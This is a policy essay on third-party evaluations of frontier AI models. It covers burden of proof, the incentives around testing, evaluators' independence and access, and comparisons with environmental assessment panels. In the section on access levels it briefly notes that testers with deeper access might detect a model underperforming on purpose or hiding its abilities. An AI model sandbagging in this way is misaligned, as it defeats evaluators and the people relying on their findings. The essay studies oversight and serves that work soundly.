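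The critics also argue that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In 2023 many leading researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Given that risk, the critics say, a company that wants to go ahead should have to show that its work won't kill everyone, and it is perverse to let the company continue until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators admit that they can't prove a model safe.

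The burden of proof matters a great deal when results are unclear. Suppose testers examine 100 models, find good evidence of danger in 10 and good evidence of safety in 30, and can't tell about the other 60. Based on the same tests, companies may release 90 of the models if the public has to prove danger, but only 30 if companies have to prove safety.

The public already had the burden of proof before anyone tested a model, because in most countries a new product is legal until legislators restrict it. Legislators can shift that burden to companies, as the United States did with drug makers after two disasters. Since 1938, drug makers have had to give regulators evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to give evidence that it works.

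Tests don't necessarily favour the companies either. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards because results were inconclusive, so they accepted the burden of proof for that decision, though not for the decision to release. The critics have a stronger case against an evaluator who reports "no evidence of danger" and lets a company repeat it as if it meant "safe".

Critics also complain that evaluations have used money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for laws. Defenders reply that legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. The EU's code supports the defenders on one point. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it can't find a suitable evaluator, and every competent evaluator makes that excuse harder to use. But governments can also use this capacity for voluntary schemes, as the White House did in June 2026, and then tell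 campaigners that the problem is being dealt with. It is unclear which effect is larger, because nobody knows what laws would exist if the evaluators had become lobbyists instead.

Even honest reassurance can do harm, because a minister who hears, correctly, that this year's models can't cause a catastrophe may worry less about next year's. Evaluators could say how long the reassurance is likely to last. If they published only alarming results instead, they would be advocates, and people would rightly discount what they said.

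Critics also say that evaluators depend on companies for access to models and so have a reason to keep their criticism mild. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can still publicly call a company's evidence poor.

### What companies, ministers and agencies gain

A company can profit from a test that has no effect on its decision. In the earlier example, a developer that would lose 35 units by delaying releases its model whatever the test finds. Suppose that being able to say it tested the model is worth 3 units, because this calms customers and might help in court. If outsiders can't tell a crude test from an accurate one, the developer buys a crude test for 1 unit, which leaves it 2 units better off, rather than an accurate test for 4, which would leave it 1 unit worse off.

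A developer that would lose only 15 units by delaying should choose the accurate test instead. That test could change its decision, which makes the result worth 4.1 units on top of the 3, for a net gain of 3.1. The crude test brings a net gain of 2, assuming it provides no useful information. A company that might change its mind therefore has a reason to pay for accuracy that nobody else will notice. A company's spending on elicitation is probably a better sign of its intentions than the length of its published report.

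Companies can also share responsibility with whoever tested the model. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic pointed out that the government and AISI had helped test its safeguards. Many readers would take AISI's testing as an approval, though it was not one. The testing did little to protect Anthropic in this case, because the government suspended the model anyway.

Evaluations let ministers act on AI without restricting a company or passing a law. The British government could announce a safety institute, AISI, at its own summit and give it no regulatory powers. If a model later causes serious harm, a minister can say that the government was testing such models, and also that the institute was never responsible for stopping them. This doesn't show that ministers set up AISI to protect themselves from blame. They may have wanted to know what the models could do, and two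 of them used its findings in 2026.

Testing helps an agency justify its existence. An agency that has to defend its budget will tend to cite the number of models it has examined, because that is easy to count and it is very hard to show that the tests changed anyone's decision. The American institute lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025 under a new administration but kept evaluation as a central task. Testing probably helped the institute survive because it is useful both to a government that worries about AI and to one that mainly wants American companies to win.

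A company can use a test to show that it is responsible, a minister to show that the government is active, and an agency to show that it is busy. After that, none of them has much reason to ask whether the test changed anything. This can happen without a conspiracy, and it is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by mutual good faith.

### When legitimation is benign

People can have good reasons to distrust whoever made a decision, even when the decision is sound. After a close election, officials may recount the votes even though they expect the same winner. A recount seldom changes the outcome, but it lets the losing side accept it. People are right to find a recount reassuring because observers from both sides can watch, and officials would have to declare a different winner if the recount showed one.

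The end of the Fable 5 shutdown had some of these features. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, restoring access was sensible with or without a new classifier. CAISI's tests of the safeguards gave officials a respectable reason to reverse their decision. But the public knows CAISI's conclusion mainly from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

Power's worry about displacement helps separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. If a fair test reassures people about a release that was safe anyway, they lose nothing. The same reassurance does harm when it leads a legislator to drop a stronger rule, or a hospital to put off repairing its computers, because someone else seems to have checked.

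## Whom do evaluators answer to?

Whether an evaluator's reassurance deserves trust depends partly on who could have punished the evaluator for giving a warning. One remedy is to isolate experts by giving them secure funding and keeping companies and politicians away from them. David Guston, a political scientist then at Rutgers University, took nearly the opposite view in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). He argued that experts who work close to politics are more secure when they answer to two parties with different interests.

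### Boundary organisations

Sociologists had spent three decades studying what separates science from everything else, and had found no fixed method or quality that does. Scientists and officials decide where the line falls case by case. Jasanoff's work on American agencies suggested that blurring the line often led to better policy than enforcing it strictly, but nobody knew how much blurring was safe.

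Guston's answer was the boundary organisation, a body that works between science and politics and has three features:

- It helps people to make things that scientists and officials can both use, each for their own purposes.
- People from both sides take part, often with professional mediators.
- It has a separate line of accountability to each side.

Guston and colleagues call some of these shared things "boundary objects". A patent is one, because a scientist can use it to prove who made a discovery first, while a politician can count it as a return on research money. Computer models of crops and groundwater were also boundary objects on the High Plains of the United States, where advisers in county offices brought farmers and university scientists together. Farmers supplied realistic inputs, and scientists supplied knowledge of the soil and water. The university employed the advisers,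 but an elected local committee could recommend hiring or firing them, so they had to satisfy both.

AISI's first result on The Last Ones was similarly useful. Researchers could use it to compare models, and ministers could put it in a letter to businesses.

Guston explains the stability of these bodies with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it. The principal can't easily tell whether the agent is competent or is doing what it promised, so it relies on incentives and monitoring. If two principals want different things and the agent favours one, the other will soon complain. The organisation lasts because both sides get something they need from it.

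An agent with two masters may also learn to avoid findings that would upset either, which prevents conflict but doesn't make the work accurate. The workshop's participants examined five candidates to see whether the idea of boundary organisations was plausible and decided that it was useful, but they did not formally test whether such organisations work better than other kinds.

### The Health Effects Institute

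In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry were fighting over exhaust standards, and neither trusted the other's science. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required the industry to prove its products did not. Car makers therefore needed research the EPA would believe. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, a senior EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent research body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI).

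The EPA and the industry each contributed about $3 million a year. They approved appointments to HEI's board, which then acted independently of them. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, was its first chair, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were members.

A research committee asked the sponsors what they needed to know, then developed projects and oversaw the scientists who carried them out. A separate review committee criticised the finished work, and HEI published the criticism in the same volume as the scientists' report. The sponsors could influence what was studied but had no obvious way to change the findings.

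In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that HEI's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended that HEI widen its research agenda, build closer relations with its sponsors and insist less on equal funding. HEI's budget had also stayed at about $6 million because the original agreement didn't provide for increases, although American consumer prices roughly doubled over the institute's first two decades.

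HEI responded in part by reanalysing other scientists' data. Its best-known reanalysis covered two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths: Harvard's Six Cities study (1993) and a larger study that used American Cancer Society data (1995). The EPA relied on both when it set new standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

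HEI arranged for an independent team to examine the confidential records. The team repeated the original calculations and then tried other methods. The Harvard researchers had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and HEI's team got 28%. The team also confirmed the main result of the Cancer Society study. The dispute continued, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to limit its use of studies whose raw data were not public. But the confirmation was hard to dismiss as the EPA's own science, because the industry that stood to lose from it had helped to fund HEI.

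The workshop's account of HEI may be somewhat generous, because its author worked for the EPA, one of the sponsors, and Powers took part in the workshop. But HEI clearly began with a law that gave companies a reason to want a tester their opponents would trust. No American federal law gives AI developers a comparable reason.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to analyse highly technical policy problems. Both its governing board and the committees that used its reports included Democrats and Republicans. Guston and colleagues credit this arrangement for OTA's reputation as politically neutral. OTA's staff had to write each study so that either party could use it, so they had to work out partisan differences in the process.

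A new Republican majority in Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting its funding, although the office had earned the respect of both parties. According to the workshop report, the majority did this mainly for "fiscal discipline" rather than to punish the office for bias.

OTA fit the theory less well than HEI did, because it answered to two political parties rather than to science and politics. Its money also came from a single budget, which the majority party controlled. One vote could therefore close OTA, whereas HEI would still have had the EPA's half of its funding if the car makers had left. A party can respect a neutral adviser without needing one, especially if it can find experts who already agree with it.

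### How AI evaluators compare

The main third-party evaluators of AI models depend on developers in different ways.

| | AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) | METR | Commercial evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | UK government, about $80 million a year | US government, $10 million a year | Donors, including AISI, and a European AI Office contract | Customers, often the developers they test |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreement with developers | Voluntary agreement with developers | Voluntary agreement, project by project | Contract |
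| Control over publication | AISI publishes many results | The White House halted public reports in June 2026 | METR publishes, but developers can withhold confidential evidence | Depends on the contract |
| Staff ties | Has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A former Anthropic researcher led it for four days | Competes with developers for staff | Vary by firm |
| Power to compel | None | None | None | None beyond the contract |

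None of these bodies can make a developer hand over a model. HEI's sponsors gave their money to a board that decided how to spend it, so a car maker that disliked one study couldn't easily stop it. But an AI developer can stop a test by not sharing the model. AISI and CAISI bring together people from science and government, and their results are useful to both. They answer formally only to a government, but they depend on developers for access to models.

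Developers had even more control early on. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements. METR candidly described this work as "informal pilots" of what an audit might involve and said that nobody should consider those models audited, even though a company gains more from calling such work an audit.

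Commercial evaluators have the most obvious conflict, because a customer who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. If a harsh report lowers an evaluator's chance of winning a $1 million renewal from 90% to 60%, writing it costs the evaluator $300,000 in expected income. Apollo Research supports fair pay for this work in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, but this is less worrying because the law requires large companies to have audits, and investors, not just the customer, can punish a negligent auditor by suing.

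METR avoids this incentive by taking no money from AI companies, although Leicht's complaint about funders who also pay for campaigns can apply to donations. But METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for research, engineering and evaluations, so a company could still hurt it by withdrawing them.

### What limited access costs

An evaluator with access to a model may still see very little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have, then combines these into three access levels.

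| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Also train it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its words | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | Also a detailed description of the company's test methods | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
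| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

A tester who can only send prompts can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. Training the model on relevant data can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Looking at its internal workings may help reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. Information from the company also matters, since a model may fail a task only because its instructions forbid it to try.

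Time is the easiest limit to measure. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. On time alone, their testing fell below the lowest of the three levels.

Short deadlines cut testing disproportionately, because testers need some of the time to get their tools working. Suppose setup takes four days, and after that the testers can run ten attempts a day. In five days they manage ten attempts. If the model fails all of them, it could still have a success rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as before. In 20 days, four times as long, they manage sixteen times as many attempts, and if the model fails all 160, the limit falls to 1.9%.

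More access creates risks and extra work for the developer. Testers could leak trade secrets or the details of safeguards, and some kinds of access let an outsider work out a model's size and design. Staff have to supervise the tests, and the release may be delayed. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that after 20 days the testers have examined a different version from the one customers will get. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and visits to the company's premises. They believe the leading developers could provide Level 2 access today.

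That seems reasonable for a large company, though the paper had to rely on public information about the access evaluators get. It also matches its access levels to the standards in the EU's code, but this is the paper's own interpretation and doesn't bind the Commission. As of January 2026, the paper had found no developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the workings of a closed model.

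METR got deeper access later in 2026, mostly to information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say over which non-public evidence it could use.

An evaluator that sees more confidential information usually has to keep more of it secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding as well as access to models. Companies would share less with an evaluator that couldn't keep secrets. But deeper access can leave the evaluator much better informed without helping readers check its conclusion, as with Anthropic's redactions.

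### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A government evaluator may have to withhold its findings from the public for other reasons. On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump's order on AI testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. The officials worried that criminals might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

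As with the classified benchmark, secrecy makes sense for details that would help attackers, but less so for an overall score or a list of the tests CAISI ran. Officials could still learn the results, so the secrecy mainly hurt outsiders, including companies choosing a model and researchers looking for mistakes in the method.

CAISI was already in trouble. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, then changed its mind four days later. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the centre's new testing agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about those agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

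CAISI did have supporters. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it, and US Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (June 26, 2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had publicly exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. The second argument partly treats publication as advocacy, a purpose that a report on an American model might not have served as well. The only assessment known so far to have appeared after the pause, published in July, was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

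By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget was about one-eighth the size of AISI's.

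Each view could be right, because a tester close to the president is more likely to be heard but less able to report bad news publicly. Like OTA, CAISI has admirers in several places but only one source of funding. Neither OpenAI nor Senator Budd had any authority over what CAISI published.

### Who tests first

AISI kept its freedom to publish, but its access to models turned out to depend on a foreign government. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

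Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported a likely reason on September 24. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), so the evidence for the request is fairly strong.

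The senior official said the United States wanted to make its own systems secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". AISI had helped test Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June, so if that was the policy, it had not previously kept AISI out.

The security argument is plausible for the same reason that the 30-day window in Trump's order is. But a queue can use up most of the testing time. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before release and the US government has exclusive access to it for 30 days, everyone else has 12 days, or about eight business days, which is less than half of what the EU's code recommends.

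The administration soon reversed its request for the restriction, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, which is good evidence that at least one American developer was still giving the institute special access.

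Neither the request nor its reversal required a law, and AISI had no enforceable right of access. The idea of two masters also doesn't cover this case, because AISI doesn't formally answer to the US government and isn't supposed to satisfy it, yet American officials could cut off its access to a new model with a request to two companies. Britain could give AISI a legal right to test models sold in the country. That would help AISI get access before a British launch, but it would help less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which was available only in the United States.

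### Staff who could work for the companies

Evaluators and developers also compete for the same people. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The ban matters because early employees of a successful AI company may have a lot of money to give away, and their donations could create the same dependence as money from the company itself.

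Rules about careers are harder to make. Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, explains in *Quick takes* why METR hires people who might otherwise work for the companies it assesses. She argues that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards, and that an evaluator who doesn't follow the latest research can't judge those arguments. On this view, evaluators who want the necessary expertise have to accept some shared staff and friendships with the companies.

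One objection to relying on evaluators with ties to AI companies is that they bring assumptions as well as knowledge. Someone who learned to test models at a company may not think to question a method that everybody there uses, and an evaluator who hopes to work there next year has a reason to soften criticism. Readers can learn about an evaluator's past jobs from disclosures, but probably not about future ones.

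METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the worst version of this worry. An outsider might not have known which internal figures to ask for. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and readers can't easily tell how much of that agreement comes from the evidence and how much from a shared way of thinking.

Some ties to developers are easier to remove than others. An evaluator who used to work for a developer and still owns $2 million of its shares gains $20,000 if a favourable report raises the share price by 1%. Selling the shares removes that incentive, and the evaluator keeps their expertise. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would partly address the conflict created by their career prospects, but it would make recruitment harder for evaluation organisations that already pay less than developers.

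How much evaluators need insiders depends on the question. They need close knowledge of how companies build models to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, or how much AI speeds up research. To judge whether a novice could follow a laboratory protocol, they mostly need a good biologist and someone who can run a trial, neither of whom has to have worked at an AI company. HEI could recruit scientists whose careers depended on neither the EPA nor the car makers, and evaluators of biological risk can recruit in much the same way.

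Burns's short time at CAISI shows that a tie to a company can hurt an evaluator even if it never affects his judgement. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, his former employer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) withdrew an initial statement that Burns would leave the centre altogether, so the government may have kept his expertise while denying him the directorship. The job included assessing Anthropic's models, and his tie to the company would have been a fair reason to keep him out of those tests, but it was a weaker reason to stop him from running tests of other companies' models.

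## What do expert assessment panels show about influence?

Governments that don't want to rely on a single evaluator can convene an assessment panel, a group of experts who review existing evidence for decision-makers. Such panels have a long record in environmental policy, with very different results. The table compares three environmental panels with three newer AI panels.

| Panel | Who chose the experts | Time to first report | Decision that followed |
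|---|---|---|---|
| US acid rain programme (NAPAP) | Federal agencies | 7 years (1980–1987) | Congress passed a law in 1990, before the final report |
| Ozone panels | Governments in the ozone treaty | 13 months (1988–1989) | Agreement in 1990 to phase out the main chemicals |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Governments nominate, a bureau of experts selects | 2 years (1988–1990) | A climate treaty in 1992, and later agreements |
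| California expert report | The governor chose three leaders, who recruited colleagues | 9 months (2024–2025) | SB 53 |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and 30 countries nominated advisers | 14 months (2023–2025), after an interim version | None clearly linked |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Members appointed in 2026 | None tied to its reports |

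### Three qualities, and the trade-offs between them

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how people used scientific advice on groundwater, El Niño forecasts, farming and fisheries. They concluded that advice works only if its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate, the same three qualities the Dutch survey later measured. Being strong on two doesn't make up for being very weak on the third. For example, governments in the biodiversity treaty largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they weren't asking.

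Improving one quality can damage another. If officials help plan a panel's work, the experts are more likely to address the right questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Keeping officials out has the opposite effects. Including more groups can make the process fairer, but may broaden the subject until no particular decision-maker finds the report useful.

Credibility and relevance sometimes improve together. Water managers on Pacific islands supplied local data for El Niño forecasts, which made the forecasts more believable to them and more relevant.

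This theory is hard to test because Cash and colleagues can't say how much of each quality is enough. Whenever a government ignores a report, someone can claim that one of the three qualities was too low. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the weaker claim that efforts to use science are "more likely to be effective" when they improve all three together.

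*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) reports similar trade-offs, based on accounts from 35 senior staff at the organisation. The staff also said they convened some committees partly to build consensus behind high-level political messages. A committee can therefore help legitimise a political message even if its members only want to get the science right.

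### Acid rain: good science, late advice

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to study acid rain for ten years. It did far more original research than a normal panel and cost about $500 million. Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to *Acid Deposition* by Riordan, who managed part of the research at the EPA.

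The budget grew because of a political stalemate. President Reagan and legislators from several Midwestern states opposed new limits on sulphur dioxide, which opponents thought might cost $4 billion a year, and wanted more research first. Supporters of the limits agreed to the research on three conditions. Their opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the research had to have a reasonable chance of narrowing that gap within five to ten years, and the government had to provide the money. The conditions were sensible, but they didn't commit anyone to act if the research found serious damage.

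NAPAP was supposed to publish assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how a new director moved its focus to natural science and the programme disbanded the group responsible for comparing policy choices. The first assessment came out two years late, and critics objected to what its summary emphasised and left out. The other two never appeared. An oversight board later found that less than 10% of the programme's money had gone to assessment.

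The final results suited neither side. According to Reason's *No Pap* (1990), they showed that acid rain had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, but that only 4% of the lakes sampled were acidic and there was no evidence of harm to crops. Congress had meanwhile written its own limits into the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. A former head of the federal ocean and atmosphere agency blamed the delay largely on politics, because the findings didn't support all of the first Bush administration's programme.

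Accounts of NAPAP's influence differ:

- Russell, in *NAPAP*, judged its influence on the law "virtually nil". He had chaired the oversight board.
- Rubin, in *Global warming research*, called it "largely irrelevant" when the time came to act.
- The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presented the 1990 law as its legacy.
- Pielke and Betsill think "irrelevant" is misleading, because the research had indirect effects and proved useful on other issues.
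- Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, credit it with lasting improvements in how the US Forest Service checks its research.

The final report can't have shaped the law, because Congress had already passed it. Earlier findings might have influenced it, though nobody in this dispute has traced a particular clause to any of them.

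A punctual report might not have led to a better law, either. Later economic studies found that most of the law's benefits came from fewer early deaths from fine particles, a danger that became much clearer after Harvard's Six Cities study in 1993. A report about lakes and crops would probably have understated the law's value.

### Ozone: a duty to act, and a list of substitutes

The US government handled the ozone layer differently because Congress had decided in advance what evidence would require action. In 1977 it told the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare by affecting the ozone layer. In October 1980 the agency acknowledged that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, were dangerous.

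The Reagan administration then did little for several years. A 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than previously thought, and some legislators tried and failed to remove the duty to act. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for not regulating. The agency settled in 1985 and agreed to hold assessment workshops and support international action.

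Pielke and Betsill argue that this legal duty, more than skilful management of research, brought the United States back into the negotiations. The timing supports them, since the EPA's new head had agreed to discuss a settlement before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. But Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the resulting treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, as a clear case of business influence. Chemical companies such as DuPont and ICI helped shape governments' positions. Both accounts could be right, because a lawsuit can force a government to negotiate without determining which terms it will accept.

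The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. Governments set up four, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel's 110 authors went through the uses of CFCs one by one. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which the UN Environment Programme published, gives their main findings:

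- Makers of foam, who used 25% of the world's CFCs, could cut their use by at least 95% by 1995.
- Users of CFC solvents, who accounted for about 16%, could stop completely by 2000.
- Some existing refrigerators and car air conditioners would need CFCs for another five to ten years after that.
- Overall, countries could cut production and consumption of the controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

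These estimates assumed that new substitutes would prove safe, although final test results were at least three years away.

The history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* records that governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund of up to $240 million for developing countries. The 2000 date matches the panel's estimate. But according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989, six months before the synthesis report, had already reached political agreement to strengthen the treaty. The panels therefore probably influenced how fast governments acted more than whether they acted.

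Governments kept giving the panels specific work. After London, governments asked them for the earliest feasible dates for further cuts and what the cuts would cost. The technology panel was still publishing reports in May 2026, according to UNEP's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)*.

Dangerous capability evaluations mostly provide the same kind of information as the science panel. A test can show that a model can break into a company's network, but an official also needs to know which safeguards would prevent this, how soon developers could add them and what legitimate uses they would block.

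### Climate: governments approve every line

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988 to review research on climate change. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how it works. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors work towards agreement through discussion instead of voting. They use standard terms for the probability of a finding, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. If they can't agree, they can describe the competing interpretations.

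Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that each sentence is consistent with the full report. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary as foreign propaganda. But governments can also demand cuts during approval. In April 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level from one summary, although the full report kept them.

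The IPCC's legitimacy was a problem from the start. Cash and colleagues note that its founders concentrated on scientific credibility, and that participants from developing countries soon complained that too few of their scientists were involved.

The IPCC's report comparing 1.5°C of warming with 2°C, which governments invited when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, had a documented effect on British policy. Because of the report, which appeared in October 2018, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target. In June 2019 Parliament made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. A government request prompted by a report is much better evidence of influence than a citation.

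Bommasani also credits the IPCC with materially improving climate outcomes, but this is harder to establish. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990, though they might have risen further without the panel. The ozone panels had an easier task because only a few large companies made CFCs and substitutes were in development. AI resembles ozone in that a few companies build the most capable models, but strict limits on those models, like limits on fossil fuels, could affect much of the economy.

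### The California report and SB 53

Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. He chose leaders from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and they worked with scholars from their own institutions. A draft came out in March 2025 and the final version in June, after outside experts had reviewed the draft.

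The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that AI lacks a "rigorous science of AI evaluation", so it also draws on simulations and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. It doesn't try to decide which models are dangerous. The final version treats developers' own reports of growing biological capabilities as evidence that the risk has increased since the veto of SB 1047. The report describes its approach as "trust but verify". It recommends more transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reporting of harmful incidents, but doesn't endorse a particular bill.

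Three weeks later, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, expanded SB 53 and cited the report as the basis. The final law requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and provides for a yearly review of its definitions. It was weaker on outside testing, where Bommasani and colleagues had wanted legal protection for third-party evaluators but SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose how far they used them.

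The report therefore influenced the contents of SB 53, but not all of them came from it. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers before the report's March draft. He had also wanted to regulate AI for some time, so the report was partly useful to him as advocacy. It could inform Newsom's new decision and make it easier for him to defend signing a bill from the senator whose bill he had vetoed the year before. The person who asked for the report could also sign the law, an advantage few panels have.

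### Two international panels without a decision to inform

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 Bletchley summit and chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as chair. He led 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bommasani calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, and points out that its writers can use work that hasn't been peer reviewed if they judge it to be good enough. A panel that excluded such work would miss many dangerous capability results, which developers often publish only in their own documents.

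On biological evaluations, the January 2025 edition reported that new models could produce instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpassed plans by experts with PhDs, but that the practical usefulness of those instructions to novices remained uncertain. A minister learns more from these two findings together than from either one alone.

The report went to the Paris summit in February 2025, where US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. No government had promised a specific action in response to any particular conclusion. The report may have influenced what officials take for granted, but it has not led to a policy comparable to the London phase-out or SB 53.

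The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel synthesises existing research in yearly reports, which must be relevant to policy but can't recommend policies. It doesn't run evaluations and can't compel companies to share their results. Bommasani doubted in 2025 that the panel's role was secure, given President Trump's remarks at the UN that September.

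The panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a group of experts chosen by one country, because the whole General Assembly appoints its members. But most leading developers are American, and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, opposed the appointments. The panel may therefore be most useful to countries that can't test models themselves and have the least influence over how companies build them.

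### What a panel can add, and what it loses

A panel can find an effect that single studies miss. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, a laboratory trial of about 150 people, like the one CSIS cites, would usually miss it. If six teams each ran such a trial, on average only about one would find a statistically significant effect, and someone who counted the significant results would probably conclude that AI made no difference. A panel that pooled the data from all of the roughly 900 participants would probably detect the effect.

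Pooling results makes sense only if the trials are similar enough, and trials of AI often use different models and tasks. Even when pooling doesn't make sense, a panel can state how confident it is in each part of the evidence. For the biological studies described earlier, it might express high confidence that AI helps people write plans and low confidence about whether it helps novices carry them out.

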